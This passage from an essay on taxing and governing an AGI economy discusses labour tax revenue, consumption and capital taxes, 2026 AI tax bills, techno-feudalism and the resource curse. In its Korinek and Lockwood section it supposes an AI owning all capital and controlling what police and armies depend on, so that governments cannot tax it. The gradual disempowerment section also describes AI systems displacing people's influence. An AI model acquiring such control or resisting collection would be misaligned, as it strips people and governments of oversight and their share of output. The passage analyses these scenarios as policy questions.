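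He thinks AI systems themselves could become the largest owners. Neither Trammell nor Patel counts them among the savers, and the law in 2026 does not let them own property. If it did, an AI could reinvest almost everything it earned, since it doesn't need food or a house. In the example of the two savers, the AI would then be in Ben's position, with Ben in Ada's.

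## Taxes and political power when income no longer comes from work

A government would need both the power to raise the money and a reason to do it before it could share out the gains of AI's owners. In modern states, both depend largely on people's work. Employers deduct tax from workers' wages, and workers usually earn a pension or unemployment benefit through contributions from their pay. Workers can also put pressure on a government by striking. In April 1893, a general strike in Belgium led parliament to give all men over 25 the vote within about a week, though richer and better-educated men received extra votes.

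### What work contributes to public revenue

Taxes on labour provided 51.5 per cent of tax revenue in the European Union in 2024, according to the European Commission (2026). Consumption provided 26.8 per cent and capital 21.6 per cent.

The share is somewhat lower across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) puts social security contributions at 25.5 per cent of revenue in 2023 and personal income tax at 23.7 per cent. Income tax also falls on dividends, pensions and the profits of the self-employed, but employees' pay accounts for about 70 per cent of income tax revenue in the 29 countries for which the OECD has a breakdown. If the same is true across all 38, employees' work provides roughly 42 per cent of all revenue.

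The US federal government collected $3,320 billion in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) estimates that $2,228 billion of this, or 67 per cent, was tax withheld at source, mostly from pay.

Replacing a worker with AI can cost the government money even when it makes the economy richer. Taxes took 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing an average single worker in the OECD in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). Suppose an employer spends $60,000 a year on such a worker, of which the government gets about $21,000, and then switches to an AI worker that costs $15,000 a year. If the $45,000 saved becomes profit and the government taxes profit at 20 per cent, it gets $9,000. It would have to tax the profit at about 47 per cent to break even,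 leaving aside any tax the AI's suppliers pay. It may also have to support the former employee.

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warn in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that many governments assume higher productivity will bring in more revenue. Revenue has not fallen so far. In the OECD, it reached a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, partly because governments raised effective tax rates on labour.

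The American think tank ITIF (2026) argues that AI will not destroy the tax base. It calculates that labour's share of American income would have to fall from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year to stop revenue growing, and that economic growth would make up the loss a year later. This is reassuring about the next few years, but less so about AGI. By the same arithmetic, a fall to 30 per cent would leave revenue about a fifth lower than otherwise, just as more people needed support. Governments would save some money by using AI workers themselves.

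### When labour income shrinks

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes could replace those on wages. Their "transformative AI" can do virtually all economically valuable work, including physical work, so it amounts to AGI. In the first of two stages they describe, labour income shrinks but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of that output.

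| Tax on | Today | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Main source | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Consumption | Supporting | Main source | Irrelevant |
| Capital | Supporting | Supporting | Main source |

If labour's share of income falls far enough, higher tax rates cannot keep revenue from the labour tax at the same share of output. If s is labour's share of income and ε is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1 per cent, the tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output. With ε at 0.5, this maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, but only 9.5 per cent when labour's share is 10 per cent. Revenue could still grow in absolute terms if output rose enough.

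A consumption tax does better because it also reaches people who live on wealth. With a 25 per cent tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, whether the $100 came from wages or from savings. This has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. The tax also falls on retired people, who may already have paid income tax on their savings.

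A constant consumption tax does not discourage saving the way a tax on the return to capital does. Someone who invests $100 at 5 per cent a year for ten years has $163. If the consumption tax reduces what they can buy by a fifth, it does so whether they spend the money now or in ten years, so saving is as worthwhile as before. A 30 per cent tax on the yearly return would leave them with only $141. A consumption tax therefore avoids most of Albrecht's objection that taxes on capital leave workers with less equipment.

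If nobody worked, a high enough consumption tax could make people's consumption almost equal. Suppose one person can afford to consume 90 and another 10, and the government divides the revenue equally between them. A 100 per cent tax would change their consumption to 70 and 30, and a 900 per cent tax to 54 and 46. In practice, people would evade such a tax or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand because the tax makes dishwashers expensive. They estimate that raising all American tax revenue from consumption would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent. If governments cannot push the rate high enough, they suggest a tax on capital as a second-best way to redistribute.

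Some income from capital is safe to tax at any stage. Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, from rents, which are any return above that. A tax on rents does not deter investment, because the investment would have gone ahead without them. Their examples include income from land, radio spectrum and monopolies. It is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

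### When AI absorbs the output

A consumption tax raises little from an owner who reinvests everything. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of the second stage, a single AI owns all capital. The law in 2026 does not allow an AI to own capital, but the model also applies if the owners are a few people who already consume as much as they want. In either case, everyone else lives on what the government collects from the capital itself.

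The government's decision has been compared to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose the AI starts the year with capital of 100 and, after spending on its own goals, ends it with 120. The government takes a percentage of the 120, and the AI starts the next year with the rest.

| Tax rate | People receive in the first year | Growth per year | People receive 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 15.2% | 81 |
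| 11% | 13.2 | 6.8% | 49 |

In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year, regardless of how productive the AI is or what it wants. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster as people get richer, there is less reason to wait, and the best rate in this example rises to about 11 per cent.

Existing taxes on company profits could be a starting point, but they let firms deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts most of the normal return that a harvesting tax would have to reach. Enforcement is the larger problem, because the model assumes that the AI pays. A government might find it hard to collect even 4 per cent from an owner that controlled everything its police and army depended on.

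### Taxes and ownership schemes proposed in 2026

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts proposals by who pays, from data centres to employers that automate. However, those who pay a tax may pass the cost on to others, and some can avoid the tax by moving.

| Measure | Who pays | Effect on growth | Can owners escape by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on tokens that consumers buy | Consumers | Small | Not easily, if it applies where the buyer lives |
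| Tax on tokens that firms buy | Firms, then their customers | Discourages useful AI along with the rest | Firms can move work abroad or run their own models |
| Tax on owning compute | Data-centre owners, then AI users | Discourages investment | They can build the next data centre elsewhere |
| Public wealth fund that buys shares | Taxpayers | Depends on the tax that pays for it | The fund can own foreign shares too |
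| Public wealth fund that takes shares | Existing shareholders | Small, unless investors fear a repeat | New companies can start abroad |
| Shares for all | Taxpayers or existing shareholders | As for the funds | As for the funds |
| Basic income | Depends on the tax behind it | Depends on the tax, and on whether people work less | Depends on the tax |

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing tokens only when consumers buy them, at least in the first stage, because a tax on business use makes production less efficient. Such a tax would also save few jobs where AI is much cheaper than people. If an hour of accounting costs $4 from an AI and $40 from a person, a 10 per cent tax raises the AI's price to only $4.40. If the AI costs $38, the same tax raises its price to $41.80, and the person keeps the job. That may be worth the loss of efficiency, since machines that are only slightly cheaper than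 workers are the most likely to lower wages. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes can steer inventors towards technology that helps workers, but only while people's work still has substantial value.

Most of the American proposals come from the left. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry and describes plans that range from taxing tokens to taxing the energy data centres use. One bill would tax tokens to pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

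Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax technology companies to finance a labour-focused fund to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). The bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data, according to a Bloomberg Tax commentary that Leahey (2026) quotes. Data is a poor measure of work, because a ten-megabyte photograph would count as a thousand units while a long contract in plain text might count as five.

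Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public part ownership of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in shares (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to citizens and finance housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

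Half of a company worth $1.9 trillion, about what Tully expected for Anthropic, comes to roughly $2,800 per American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get about $110. The payment would grow with the company, so the fund works best as insurance, paying little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI takes over most work. In theory, an unexpected tax on existing capital doesn't harm investment, but investors might then expect another. If they thought there was a one in five chance of losing half of a new company, their expected return would drop by a tenth.

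In its own plan, published in April 2026, OpenAI suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains, company profits and possibly automated labour (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It also proposed a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan a starting point (The Next Web, 2026). Such a fund could cost OpenAI's shareholders far less than Sanders's bill.

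Giving shares directly to individuals would make it harder for a later government to spend the money on something else. But people who need cash may sell their shares, as many Russians did with the vouchers for state companies they received in 1992. A basic income avoids this problem because future payments are harder to sell. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion, which a consumption tax of roughly 20 per cent could cover if spending stayed the same. Anyone who spent less than the average of about $59,000 would receive more than they paid in tax. Small payments do not seem to stop people working, though a payment large enough to live on might. Marinescu and the economist Damon Jones found that Alaska's yearly oil dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, had no clear effect on total employment.

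Owners' ability to move matters most for taxes on profits. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for the most profitable companies worldwide, building on the OECD's existing plan for a minimum tax. Governments would have to coordinate, but a country with cheap energy and few people could gain a great deal by staying out.

### Techno-feudalism

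How much governments can safely tax AI companies depends partly on whether the companies' income comes mainly from rents. In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist Yanis Varoufakis argued that the largest technology companies do get their income this way, and that capitalism has therefore ended. In his account, they now own the places where others trade instead of competing in markets. Apple, for example, has taken up to 30 per cent of what app developers earn from its customers, much as a lord took part of the harvest. Users supply posts and data without pay, like serfs improving the lord's estate. Stiefenhofer also uses the word "technofeudalism" for his prediction about AGI.

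The writer Evgeny Morozov had already argued against the idea that capitalism has given way to a new feudalism in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He pointed out that technology companies compete with each other and invest heavily in research and equipment, which feudal lords had little need to do. Besides employing wage labour, capitalists have always used monopoly and state power, so finding these in Silicon Valley does not show that capitalism is over.

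Anthropic fits Morozov's description better, since it spends heavily on computing and its customers can leave at any time. Suppliers of scarce chips look more like Varoufakis's feudal lords, at least for now. If Varoufakis is right, a government could tax the whole industry heavily without reducing investment, but if Morozov is right, the same tax would reduce investment except where it fell on monopoly profits.

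### States that do not need their people

Both arguments depend on the government wanting to tax the owners on the public's behalf. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that it might stop wanting to. States invest in schools, health and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A state that gets its income from oil can neglect its citizens and still be rich, a problem known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere, since AI workers would provide the income. A public wealth fund would not remove this danger, because the government itself would then depend on AI profits.

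Norway is a counterexample. Oil companies discovered a large field there in 1969, and the state has since taken most of their profits. It now taxes them at 78 per cent, and it has saved much of the money in a fund for future generations. Norwegians are among the richest and freest people in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong institutions Norway had before it found oil, including universal suffrage since 1913.

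Norway is a limited test, though, because its government never stopped needing workers. Wages still provide most of its personal income tax, according to the OECD. Its oil fields also cannot move abroad, whereas AI companies can build their next data centre elsewhere. So Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not that it would survive if its people's work became worthless.

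The Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison, and they do provide for their citizens. Kuwait gives its citizens public jobs, free health care and subsidies, but the emir suspended parliament in 2024. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce and have far fewer rights than citizens, most of whom could live without working. The country depends on the foreigners' labour, but this has given them little power. People in a rich AI economy might, like Gulf citizens, live comfortably without governing.

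Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011, using records going back to 1800, that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to depend on oil. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen then found that the harm appeared only from about the late 1970s, after many governments had taken over their oil industries. If they are right, AI income would be most dangerous to democracy where the state controls it directly.

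### Did scarce labour produce democracy?

The argument also implies that people gained political power because rulers needed their work. Some evidence supports this. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century and made surviving workers scarce. Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler (2021) found that the parts of Germany that lost the most people later had more inclusive local politics and, centuries afterwards, gave less support to the Nazis. In the United States, Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff found that frontier states, which wanted settlers, led the way in extending the vote to men without property.

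But labour scarcity had the opposite effect in eastern Europe, where landowners responded by tying peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1970 that serfdom and slavery tend to arise where land is plentiful and workers are few, because free workers would then be expensive. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011) explained both outcomes with a model in which scarcity makes workers more valuable to coerce but also gives them better alternatives if they escape, so coercion decreases only if the second effect is stronger.

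Workers seem to gain political power when they can withhold their labour or take it elsewhere. AGI would remove that source of power, but people in democracies would still have their votes, and could also use them before their work lost its value. Democracy may also outlast the conditions that helped to create it. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 had ever collapsed, although people in those countries still earned most of their income by working.

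### Losing control gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how votes might lose their influence even if no AI or dictator seized power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Firms need customers and employees, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, there is less pressure on each system to respond to people.

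The systems could also weaken each other's safeguards. An AI company might use its profits to lobby for lighter regulation, and a government that depended on the company's taxes might agree. Voters might form their opinions by talking to the company's products. Any country that insisted on human officials and human soldiers could fall behind rivals that did not.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that AI would not help people defend their interests. A voter with a capable and loyal AI adviser might understand a budget better than most members of parliament do now, and could organise with others with little effort. Kulveit and colleagues are more convincing about force. Rulers have always had to worry that soldiers would refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and an army of obedient machines would remove that worry.

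### A social contract that both sides would keep

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, looks for an arrangement that could last. He starts from Rousseau's idea that a government is legitimate only if it rests on collective agreement and mutual obligation, and argues that people have met their obligations largely through work. In his model, AGI capital grows through investment and by improving itself. If it improves by 10 per cent a year and loses 4 per cent to wear, it grows by 6 per cent even without investment. The government taxes the income from this capital and pays out the revenue as a basic income, while people and the owners of AGI bargain over the amount.

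The economics is weak. Stiefenhofer's prediction that wages fall to zero fails for the same reason as in his earlier papers. His basic equations also don't support his expectation that the basic income will keep up demand for goods. They assume that everyone spends the same fraction of their income, so moving money from owners to workers does not change total spending. The transfer would raise spending if poorer people spent a larger fraction, as they usually do.

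The bargaining part is more useful. Stiefenhofer finds that a stable agreement is possible if both sides always do better by keeping it than by breaking it, but that concentrated political power or a technological shock can destroy it. Suppose the owners receive 1,000 a year and a general strike would cost them 200. They would pay up to 200 to avoid it. If AI workers could keep almost everything running, so that a strike cost only 20, the owners would pay no more than 20.

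People could get better terms while employers still needed them, but the owners of AGI might stop paying later. Stiefenhofer suggests public or cooperative ownership of AGI as well as taxes and a basic income. Ownership would give people a claim they would not have to renegotiate every year, if the courts still enforced it and the police still obeyed the courts.
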